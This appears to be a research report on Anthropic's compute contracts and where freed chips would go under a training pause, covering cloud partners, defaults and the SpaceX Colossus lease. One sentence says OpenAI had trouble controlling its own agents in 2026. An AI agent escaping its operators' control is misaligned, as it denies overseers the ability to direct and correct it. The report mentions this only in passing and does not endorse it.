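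Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its October filing (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*), so journalists calculated their own. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. The cloud figure includes the full value of the SpaceX deal, so Anthropic could avoid paying about a quarter of that figure by giving notice. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a Fortune report, added $417 billion of signed agreements to $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for later years. MarketWatch's total of $807 billion, cited by IBTimes UK, includes both fixed commitments and spending that may never happen.

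In November, Anthropic published its own total for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total was $895.4 billion in the first amendment to its IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, and $900.9 billion in the second, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The second figure was unchanged when the shares listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a further $150–175 billion that carries no fixed dollar commitment.

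The contracts in the table add up to about $714 billion. The rest of Anthropic's total comes from other contracts, worth $187 billion if the total includes the SpaceX deal in full and about $307 billion if it leaves that deal out. Much of this remainder is probably for buildings and power, since some commitments run until 2045 and no AI chip stays useful for that long.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about half falls due by the end of 2030.

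### How much of the compute goes to research

A pause would at first free only the training chips, so the amount released depends on how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) attributes $2.38 billion (27 per cent) of this to serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion (7 per cent) to free access, which leaves at least $5.93 billion (66 per cent) for training, research and Anthropic's internal use.

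A training pause would free only part of the $5.93 billion, which also pays for safety research and for the copies of Claude that Anthropic's staff use. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know how much of the $5.93 billion goes into training new frontier models. Kahn gives a larger figure of $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure, but this exceeds the entire compute bill for the period and may include other research costs, such as salaries.

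The split may also have changed since June. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months was about $18.8 billion, according to Observer, so the third quarter alone cost more than the first half. If the first-half proportions still held, about $47 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would pay for training, research and internal use. That is the most a one-year pause could release, though the figure is rough because payments due in a year do not exactly match the computing done in it.

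### If Anthropic stops training and keeps paying

Anthropic could afford to keep paying through a one-year pause. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Its share sale and a private placement then brought in roughly $105 billion before fees. Together these would cover the $70.7 billion due in the coming year more than three times over, even if Anthropic earned nothing. A pause of several years would be much harder to sustain because payments rise in later years. If half the total is due by the end of 2030, they would average about $117 billion a year after September 2027.

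Anthropic's control over chips it stopped using would depend on the type of contract. Under a lease, a tenant normally keeps the equipment as long as it pays the rent, so Anthropic could switch off leased chips and nobody else could use them. A cloud commitment is a promise to spend money, and the terms reported for Google and Amazon set a dollar amount without mentioning particular machines. If Anthropic stopped using some of Amazon's chips, Amazon might rent them to another customer and still charge Anthropic for any shortfall in its committed spending, unless a separate agreement reserved the chips for Anthropic. Such an agreement probably covers Amazon's Rainier data centre campus, which Mint describes as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

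The cost of a pause also depends on when Amazon and Google measure any shortfall in Anthropic's spending, which the published terms don't make clear. If they measure it at the end of the contract, Anthropic could spend less during a paused year, while other customers used the machines, then spend more afterwards and owe nothing extra. If they measure it every year, Anthropic would have to pay for unused capacity straight away, which gives it a strong reason to find another use for the chips.

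In late 2026 Anthropic did most of its computing on machines belonging to four competitors: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* describes how the company has begun to change this through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres. UA.News puts the programme's lease payments at $125.2 billion before interest. This may be the Broadcom leases counted differently, so adding it to the Broadcom lease figure could count the same payments twice. Broadcom's equipment starts arriving in 2027, so a pause in 2028 would probably leave Anthropic in control of more of its chips than a pause in 2026 would have.

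Anthropic could quickly move many of its training chips to customers' work. Downing describes its compute as a single shared pool, and the company has its own software for spreading work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It has also had more demand than it could serve. The Indian Express reported that Claude Code, its programming tool, became so popular that the company had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices.

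Filling all the chips with customer demand would still take time. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $3 billion on serving customers, including free users. Using all the chips to serve them would nearly triple that spending. According to Kahn, the cost of serving paying customers rose 135 per cent over the previous year. At that rate, filling the chips would take about 15 months, or longer if new chips arrived in the meantime. Demand might also grow more slowly without new models.

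But because Anthropic would owe much of the money anyway, it could cut prices steeply to keep its chips in use. Rivals would then lose some customers to Claude, which would free some of their chips for training but reduce the revenue that pays for it. So some frontier training could move to rivals even if Anthropic kept all its chips.

The company also has unusual freedom to leave chips idle. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to force the company to make money from the chips, although lenders and suppliers could still pressure it through the terms of their financing.

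### Subletting and handing chips back

It is unclear whether Anthropic may rent out its unused capacity. CNA, Mint and UA.News describe terms for payment, cancellation or default, but none mentions subletting.

If Anthropic has the right to sublet the chips, it could rent them to universities or drug companies and turn down frontier developers. The universities and drug companies might then give up capacity elsewhere, however, which a frontier developer could use. If Anthropic lacks that right, other companies can get the chips only through the owner.

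Selling more access to Claude is a partial substitute for subletting. Customers who buy Claude's answers use Anthropic's chips but cannot run a training program on those chips. However, rival developers can train their own models on the answers. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's account of the prospectus suggests that these customers probably included AI labs training models on Claude's answers. Very cheap access during a pause might make this more common.

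Anthropic could also negotiate. In a shortage, Amazon could find a new customer for a block of chips almost at once, perhaps at a higher price than Anthropic pays, so it might forgive part of the minimum payment if Anthropic gave the chips up. Both companies would gain. A take-or-pay clause therefore does not prevent reallocation, although Anthropic has to agree to it if it has reserved particular machines.

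Anthropic would have to weigh the money it saved by giving back its chips against the difficulty of getting the capacity back when it wanted to restart. It told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Keeping the chips looks like the better choice for a one-year pause, but that changes if Anthropic expects to be stopped for much longer or if its revenue falls quickly.

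### If Anthropic defaults, or a supplier stops serving it

Anthropic cannot cancel its main contracts at will, so default is the main way the chips would return to their owners without its agreement. Investors treat default as a real but modest risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

A pause in training would probably not make Anthropic default within a year, but a rapid loss of customers might eventually do so. Kahn reports that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, only 15 per cent of what it must pay suppliers in the year to September 2027.

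A pause would make some of Anthropic's financing harder to get, and could delay it if construction slowed. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in three instalments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. Observer reported that AMD may buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic deploys AMD's chips.

Broadcom's terms are more flexible. Anthropic may cover lease payments on its chips by issuing up to $42 billion in notes that Broadcom can convert into shares. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, which on the full amount would raise yearly interest from about $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion. Broadcom could then also convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price. Existing shareholders would own a smaller share of the company, but Anthropic would keep its chips.

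If Anthropic defaulted, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would get their machines back and could rent them out or give them to their own model teams. Under a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy the Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the amount still outstanding, it will cover the difference.

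Suppose $40 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. The guaranteed level is 72.5 per cent of $40 billion, or $29 billion, so Broadcom pays $9 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. If the chips sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would still lose $11 billion. Broadcom has the strongest reason to find a buyer because it pays for every dollar the price falls below the guaranteed level. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion.

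Finding that buyer may be difficult. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because they suit fewer users. Google is the most obvious taker, since it runs its own models on TPUs. A default on these leases could therefore send the chips to one of Anthropic's main rivals at a low price. If Google had enough TPUs of its own, some of the leased chips might sit idle, which is much less likely for Nvidia chips in a shortage.

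If Amazon cut off service to Anthropic without cause, it would probably commit the material breach that allows Anthropic to cancel. Amazon would get its chips back but lose its claim to whatever remained of the $110 billion. Microsoft's contract reportedly gives it a chance to fix a breach before Anthropic can cancel.

A government ban on training is neither a breach by the supplier nor a default by Anthropic, so Anthropic might have to keep paying for chips it could no longer legally train on. The contracts may contain a clause that excuses a party when a government intervenes, but the published accounts do not describe one. If the order also banned sales, Anthropic would lose most of its income while still owing the payments, and would be much more likely to default.

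### Chips not yet delivered

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. A pause in 2027 would therefore affect about as much incoming capacity as Anthropic already had.

How freely a supplier can redirect this capacity depends on how firm the order is. The Broadcom leases bind both sides, so Broadcom could not send the chips to another customer while Anthropic met its obligations. But Anthropic could ask for later delivery, and Broadcom would have little reason to refuse if another customer wanted the production slot. That is likely while TSMC is short of capacity. The other customer would then get its chips sooner, and Anthropic would have fewer to restart with.

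Suppliers can most easily redirect the capacity that carries no fixed dollar commitment. In October Anthropic estimated that it would pay $125–150 billion for extra TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The $150–175 billion reported in November appears to be an update of this estimate. If Anthropic scaled back, Google could sell its part of that capacity to another developer or use it for its own models. A pause limited to 2027 would end before the first of these chips arrived, so it would affect them only if it led Anthropic to lower its plans for later years.

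Anthropic is working with former cryptocurrency miners, including TeraWulf and Hut 8, which have land and power connections and can open data centres sooner than the large cloud companies. For some sites, Anthropic is buying the chips and cooling equipment and helping to design the building. If it withdrew, the operator would normally keep the land, the building and the power connection, and Anthropic would keep the equipment it had bought. A new tenant would then have to supply its own equipment or buy Anthropic's.

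As long as power and finished sites are scarce, new tenants should not be hard to find. But the buildings were designed around Anthropic's equipment, and a new tenant might want changes that would delay its move. Fluidstack had already objected to some of Anthropic's designs because it feared that power fluctuations could cut off the electricity and damage machines, and the two companies had to agree on a solution.

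## How Microsoft, Amazon and Google divide chips between their own models and outside developers

If Anthropic gives up capacity in a partner's cloud, the partner decides who uses it next. It can use the chips for its own products, give them to the researchers who build its in-house models, or rent them to a customer, possibly another frontier developer. In 2026 Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had more demand for AI chips than they could meet, so they were already making this choice every quarter.

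### Microsoft

On a July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed more than a dozen new in-house models, which the company calls MAI (Microsoft, 2026). They included its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before answering. Nadella said that a small MAI coding model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at much lower cost. He also said that an MAI security model outperformed Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost, but Microsoft had paired its model with a system of cooperating security agents, so that system accounts for part of the result.

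These are cheap models for particular jobs. Nadella said that developers who used the MAI coding model still got frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-2026, Microsoft had a productive model team but did not claim to have a frontier model.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said on the January 2026 earnings call that the company first supplies chips to its own applications, mainly the Microsoft 365 and GitHub versions of its Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2026). Its research and development teams come next, and Azure, its cloud business, gets the remainder. Hood said that if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its growth "would have been over 40" per cent, compared with the reported 39 per cent.

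The difference between those figures is small. Azure and related services earned just over $75 billion in the year to June 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company. That is about $19 billion a quarter, so one percentage point of growth is worth roughly $190 million. In the same quarter Microsoft spent about $25 billion on short-lived equipment, mostly GPUs and ordinary processors. Hood's remark shows that other parts of Microsoft took some of the new GPUs, but not how many, because "over 40" has no upper limit and chips switched on late in a quarter earn only a few weeks' rent.

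It also doesn't show how many chips went to MAI. In January, Nadella described OpenAI models running Copilot as one of Microsoft's largest workloads, and Copilot's research tool could also use Claude. Much of the computing that comes first in Hood's order therefore runs outside developers' models in Microsoft's products. Only the research share could help MAI reach the frontier, and that share also supports other product development.

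Hood was describing how Microsoft plans for new chips, but the company behaved differently when capacity turned up unexpectedly. In the quarter to December 2025, efficiency gains let it move some capacity to Azure, where customers paid for it within the quarter. In the quarter to June 2026, efficiency gains and earlier deliveries gave Azure extra capacity, which it sold at once. Chips handed back by Anthropic would also be unexpected capacity, so these episodes may be a better guide than the planned order. The comparison is imperfect because efficiency gains free up capacity scattered across many machines, whereas Anthropic might return a large connected cluster that researchers would want.

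Microsoft also has commercial reasons to spread its capacity widely. In October 2025, Nadella said the company would turn down business that was too concentrated, and that it had to fund its own research and model capability (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). A year later he dismissed reliance on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), though he remained open to large deals if the price was right.

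Microsoft's figures fit that policy. Nearly 90 per cent of its cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies, and these customers accounted for all the growth in its order backlog between March and June. If Anthropic left, Microsoft could still sell to many businesses that will never train a frontier model.

OpenAI is the large exception, accounting for about 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog in January 2026, or some $280 billion. Hood said that Microsoft had sold the GPUs in some of its largest contracts for their entire useful life. Her order of priority therefore applies only to chips that no customer has reserved, and would apply to Anthropic's only after Anthropic gave up its claim to them.

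### Amazon

Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024 and has marketed them mainly on price and speed. They were not among the strongest models in late 2026. Amazon has also relied on Claude in its own products, including the version of Alexa it launched in 2025.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2025 that the company was selling AI capacity as fast as it could install it. That suggests customers would soon pay to use any chip that was freed, but it is little evidence of how Amazon ranks its own Nova models against outside customers.

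When Anthropic and Amazon struck a new deal in April 2026, Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads," Hindustan Times reported. Amazon has also become a major supplier to OpenAI. The two signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement in November 2025 and expanded it in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years. As part of the expansion, OpenAI agreed to use a large amount of capacity on Trainium, the chip that also makes up much of what Anthropic rents from Amazon. Before the expansion, if Anthropic had not used a Trainium cluster, Amazon would have had few other customers able to train a frontier model on it.

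### Google

Google is the only one of the three whose in-house models, the Gemini family, compete directly with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. It trains them on its own TPUs, the same kind of chip it rents to Anthropic.

Google said in the first half of 2026 that slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute that year would go to its cloud business. The rest supports Google's research and its consumer products, such as search. The cloud share includes chips that run Gemini for business customers, so outside developers may get less than half of Google's compute.

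Google's cloud revenue doubled under this arrangement to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to Azure's $33.2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). That growth makes it very unlikely that Google was severely restricting outside customers' access to chips across the board, though the figure includes Gemini sales and ordinary office software.

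Google also needs the money. Its parent, Alphabet, spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 per cent after it reported this, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room*. Renting chips to a competitor brings in cash at once, while training a larger Gemini model costs money now for income that may come later.

OpenAI has used Google's cloud since 2025, but neither company has announced a contract on the scale of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic is a much bigger customer of Google's. If its $121.3 billion minimum were spread evenly to July 2033, it would pay Google about $18 billion a year, or roughly 15 per cent of the cloud unit's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same calculation for Microsoft gives about $7 billion a year, or 5 per cent of Azure's revenue. A withdrawal by Anthropic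 would therefore free the most capacity at Google, the partner best able to use it for a rival frontier model.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own products. It adds that they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which would help them undercut it, and that its ties to them have drawn antitrust scrutiny.

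The risk has grown as Anthropic has come to rely more on the three clouds as resellers. According to Hindustan Times, they brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. A partner could hurt Anthropic without withholding chips, by steering those customers to other models. Microsoft already has the means to do this. Nadella told analysts in July 2026 that "every model is substitutable" in its new system, and by October nine in ten Copilot queries used a mode in which Microsoft's software picks the model, as Millward reported. If that software chose Claude less often, Anthropic would need fewer chips at Microsoft and would have a weaker case for asking for more.

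But a partner that pushed Claude aside would lose income. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to its sales partners, a group that includes the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion. Its revenue for the period was $16.3 billion, so sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion and the fees were roughly a third of that, or slightly less if other partners received some of them. The clouds earn this on top of the rent Anthropic pays for chips. A cloud that sold Nova, MAI or Gemini instead would keep the whole price, but it would have to pay for the computing and research itself, and the customer might prefer to buy Claude from another cloud.

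### The reports of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the three increasingly saw it as a competitor. Two of the reports, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) and the Ukrainian article *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), have almost the same wording. The Ukrainian article credits a Wall Street Journal story about a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The two reports should probably count as one piece of evidence, which comes from a document in which Anthropic had good reason to list every risk.

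The reports claim that Anthropic was short of capacity and that its partners' attitude had changed. Neither report describes a partner refusing Anthropic chips and giving them to its own model team. The two claims fit at least three explanations: a general shortage, a preference for in-house work, and a response to some constraint on Anthropic. Someone who already believes that compute flows to whoever is willing to race could easily read the claims as cause and effect and conclude that partners had begun redirecting compute.

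### A general shortage

The shortage began before the reports. Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft was behind on capacity and no longer expected relief in the year to June 2026. In October 2026 she said that demand still exceeded supply and that other companies had been late in delivering capacity to Microsoft (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Anthropic also reported that TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand.

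Anthropic also had problems with suppliers that had no frontier model of their own to favour, so a preference for in-house models cannot explain those problems. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, noted in November 2026 that Anthropic might cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda had missed a lease deadline. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depended on financing that was not yet in place.

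Anthropic's own planning contributed to its compute shortage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, its executives realised in late 2025 that the company was running out of compute. Amodei said that December that the range of possible demand was so wide "it's hard to avoid making a mistake". A company that orders too little in a market with long queues stays short for a long time, even if every supplier treats it fairly. At a Group of 20 event in September 2026, Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, attributed the problem to power and labour. He did not mention rivalry with the cloud companies, but customers seldom criticise their main suppliers in public.

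A lack of money seems a less likely cause, at least for Anthropic. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) used the company's expansion as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Financing is a more serious obstacle for small suppliers like Nscale, and this leaves Anthropic more dependent on the three clouds.

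### A preference for in-house work

Microsoft's stated order of priority is the strongest evidence for this explanation. It puts the company's own applications and researchers ahead of Azure customers, which include Anthropic. Herrera also describes Microsoft as struggling to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. But the order applied to every Azure customer and was in place by January 2026, so it can't show that Microsoft singled out Anthropic.

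A survey offers weaker support. Patience cites a November 2026 poll in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini. Gemini's figure was the lowest, as one would expect if Google gave its own model priority. But ChatGPT's was close, and OpenAI also rents most of its compute. Demand for Claude had grown faster than Anthropic expected, and some of the limits were allowances that Anthropic itself set in its price plans.

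The main evidence against this explanation is that the cloud companies kept signing deals to give Anthropic more capacity, which a company determined to hold back a competitor would not do. Amazon made its new deal with Anthropic in April 2026, and the minimums that Anthropic owes Google and Microsoft rose in the weeks after the September draft.

However, the contracts run for years, so a partner could keep scarce chips for itself in 2026 while selling Anthropic capacity that arrives later. Google's extra TPU capacity for Anthropic, for example, will not arrive before 2028. The contracts are therefore evidence against a lasting policy of exclusion, but Google could still have given Gemini priority on the chips it installed in 2026.

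### A response to a constraint on Anthropic

This explanation has the least support. The redirection argument begins with a developer giving up compute, whereas the October reports describe one asking for more than it could get. The timing is also wrong, because Anthropic ran short in late 2025, long before Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. Its filing discloses that it paused some of its training for about a month, but it was looking for chips before, during and after the pause.

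Google raised its commitments to Anthropic, although a supplier might hesitate to reserve chips for a lab if it expected regulators to restrict that lab in, say, 2027. The take-or-pay clauses left Google with little risk.

A supplier's refusal to provide chips would also constrain Anthropic. If the cloud companies were withholding chips to use for their own models, Anthropic would be losing compute to competition, not to a pause or safety measure of its own. Evidence of this would show that partners are willing to take capacity for themselves. It would also weaken the case against pausing, since Anthropic would be falling behind them whether it paused or not.

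### Evidence that would tell them apart

| Explanation | Anthropic's orders | Other customers' orders | When the shortfall starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shortage | Arrive late or incomplete | Fall short by a similar proportion | When demand outruns supply, in 2025 or earlier |
| Preference for in-house work | Fall short even at prices that others pay | Other frontier developers also fall short; customers that do not compete do better | When the in-house team needs more chips |
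| Response to a constraint | Anthropic stops using chips it had reserved | Some receive chips that Anthropic had reserved | Soon after the constraint |

The most useful figure would be each customer's fill rate, meaning the compute it received divided by the compute it requested at the going price. If Google delivered 70 per cent of what Anthropic, OpenAI and a large bank each requested, a general shortage would explain all three rates. If the bank received 95 per cent and both developers 50 per cent, Google would appear to be disadvantaging competitors, although it might also be avoiding reliance on a few large customers, as Microsoft says it does. Separating those motives would require comparing the developers with equally large customers that build no models.

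Cloud companies do not publish fill rates. Antitrust investigators could ask for them, along with internal requests for chips from the Gemini, Nova and MAI teams. Anthropic's quarterly reports should provide less precise evidence. Patience expects the first report to show how much of the roughly $70 billion due over the following year is for capacity already in service. If the small cloud companies deliver late while Amazon, Google and Microsoft deliver on time, that would suggest a general shortage. The reverse would raise more suspicion that the three are favouring their own models.

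### Who would use chips that Anthropic gave up

Google could turn the freed chips into a stronger frontier model faster than Microsoft or Amazon could, because its researchers could add them to training runs they had already planned, without adapting their software. But its cash flow is negative and cloud customers are waiting, so it might prefer to rent out most of the chips. It would also need some of the rest to serve people who moved from Claude to Gemini.

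Amazon would more likely rent the constrained lab's chips to another developer than use them to expand Nova, its own model family. Nova trails the leading models, and Amazon would not immediately gain the research skill to catch up by using more chips. OpenAI has already agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips and could take over a cluster as its software for them matured. The chips would then still be used for frontier training, at a company that had trouble controlling its own agents in 2026.

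Microsoft designed its linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin for large training runs. But its published MAI results are for small, inexpensive models, and a frontier model would be a considerable step up for its MAI team. Copilot and ordinary Azure customers would probably use much of the freed capacity, and OpenAI would be the most likely customer for a large block.

Microsoft would earn both rent and a share of revenue on chips it rents to OpenAI, because it is reportedly entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to The Daily Upside. If OpenAI paid $10 billion for a block of chips and earned $15 billion with them, Microsoft would receive the rent and another $3 billion. An enterprise customer would have to pay $13 billion for the same block to match that. A large enough offer from OpenAI could therefore outweigh Nadella's wish for a broad customer base.

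A rough calculation shows how much depends on Google. If Anthropic's minimum payments to the three were spread evenly over their contracts, about 49 per cent would go to Google, 32 per cent to Amazon and 19 per cent to Microsoft. Suppose Anthropic gave up capacity in those proportions, and that 60 per cent of Google's part went into frontier training, 40 per cent of Amazon's and 20 per cent of Microsoft's. These percentages are guesses. The total would be

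0.49 × 60 + 0.32 × 40 + 0.19 × 20 ≈ 46 per cent.

If Google instead rented most of its part to ordinary customers and only 20 per cent went into frontier training, the total would drop to about 26 per cent. Raising Microsoft's figure from 20 to 60 per cent would add only about 8 percentage points. The calculation leaves out SpaceX and the chips Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Anthropic's training chips may also be distributed differently from its payments.

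## Cases in which computing capacity passed to another user

Chips, data-centre leases and mining machines have changed hands on a large scale several times since 2021. These transfers give some idea of whether owners find new users for capacity that one user gives up, who those users are, how quickly they arrive, what they pay and how much capacity goes unused in between. None of the transfers happened because a frontier lab was restrained for safety. SpaceX rented out chips it was using badly, Microsoft dropped leases it thought it could do without, China banned cryptocurrency mining, and Nvidia lost permission to sell to one country. The cases therefore cannot show how rivals would react to a pause, whether Anthropic would hand over its chips, or whether the new users would be less careful with them.

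### SpaceX's Colossus data centres

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and with it the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Three months later it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that put the mix at about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s.

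SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 in large part because it mixes chip generations. In a training run, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. The cluster reportedly delivered only 11 per cent of its theoretical computing power, against 40 per cent or more at Meta and Google. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story with anonymous sources, reports that SpaceX had also hoped to link Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away, but delays on an ageing network hindered this. Musk's explanation was that SpaceX had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, which uses one generation of chips throughout.

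Anthropic wanted the chips mainly to answer customers' requests, which it can split among machines that don't need to be synchronized. It promised subscribers higher usage limits when it announced the deal. If Anthropic achieved even 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical performance, the same machines would have done more than three times as much work as before the transfer. A transfer can therefore increase the world's useful compute without adding any chips.

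The companies announced the agreement on 6 May 2026, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while capacity came online. The first block therefore took about two months. Anthropic also booked part of Colossus 2. On 5 June, Google signed a contract with SpaceX for about 110,000 GPUs, which SpaceX had to deliver by the end of September. Cape Fear Advisors argues in a newsletter analysis of the filings, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, that those GPUs could not yet have been running, because SpaceX would otherwise have charged the full rate at once.

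Anthropic's first disclosed price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs at the two Colossus sites. That is about $5.27 per GPU per hour, including processors, storage and networking, compared with about $11.46 for Google, which pays $920 million a month. The age of the chips probably explains most of the gap. Before the price was public, the Mirae analysts estimated that Colossus 1 would bring in $5–6 billion a year at market lease rates. If they were right, the other $9–10 billion of Anthropic's yearly payment covered roughly 105,000 chips at Colossus 2, at $10–11 per chip per hour, which is close to Google's rate.

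By October, further agreements had raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and the possible total to $120.5 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that neither side can cancel the amended agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits are between April and June 2027. If a pause began in January 2027, Anthropic would still have to pay for these chips for several months.

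Musk has given two reasons why SpaceX might want the capacity back. In May he said that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the chips if compute became "super tight". He had also claimed a right to reclaim them if Anthropic's AI took actions that harm humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. The reported contract terms contain no such clause, but SpaceX could still reclaim the chips by giving 90 days' notice. A competitor can thus constrain Anthropic for a stated safety reason, a commercial one or both, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

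What SpaceX lost by giving up the chips is less clear. Just before the announcement, it gave users about two weeks' notice that it would retire several older Grok models, and Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which draws on New York Times reporting, SpaceX ended its AI companions project in September and broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator in November. But less than half of Colossus's capacity was in use during 2025, before the lease, so SpaceX's difficulties with Grok look more like a cause of the deal than a result.

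Rental income may still be changing how SpaceX uses its chips. In August Musk renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he reportedly told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark scores. SpaceX had a frontier programme and an owner who wanted to win, but it rented chips out, contrary to the assumption that a developer with spare chips will use them to race. SpaceX has continued to compete, however. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and its AI division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

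Rent from Anthropic supports SpaceX's investment in AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that renting to the two companies brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That seems too high for the third quarter, when the whole AI division, including Grok and the programming tool Cursor, made up 52 per cent of revenue. Anthropic accounted for 34.5 per cent, or about $5 billion, if Bloomberg is right that it is the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's accounts. The division made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter, but with the same costs and no revenue from Anthropic, it would have lost about $4.6 billion.

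In May the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed its Anthropic agreements as exhibits to its share offering. SpaceX replied that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", given the shortage, or used for its own models. This is the most direct statement any supplier has made about where Anthropic's compute would go. However, SpaceX was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic, so it had reason to make the chips sound easy to place. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) presents the reply alongside the terms that Anthropic later filed. The payments have more than doubled since the reply.

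In November an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that Anthropic would not extend the deal beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he expected Anthropic to extend. A week later he said Anthropic might want another ten gigawatts, but no contract exists for that capacity.

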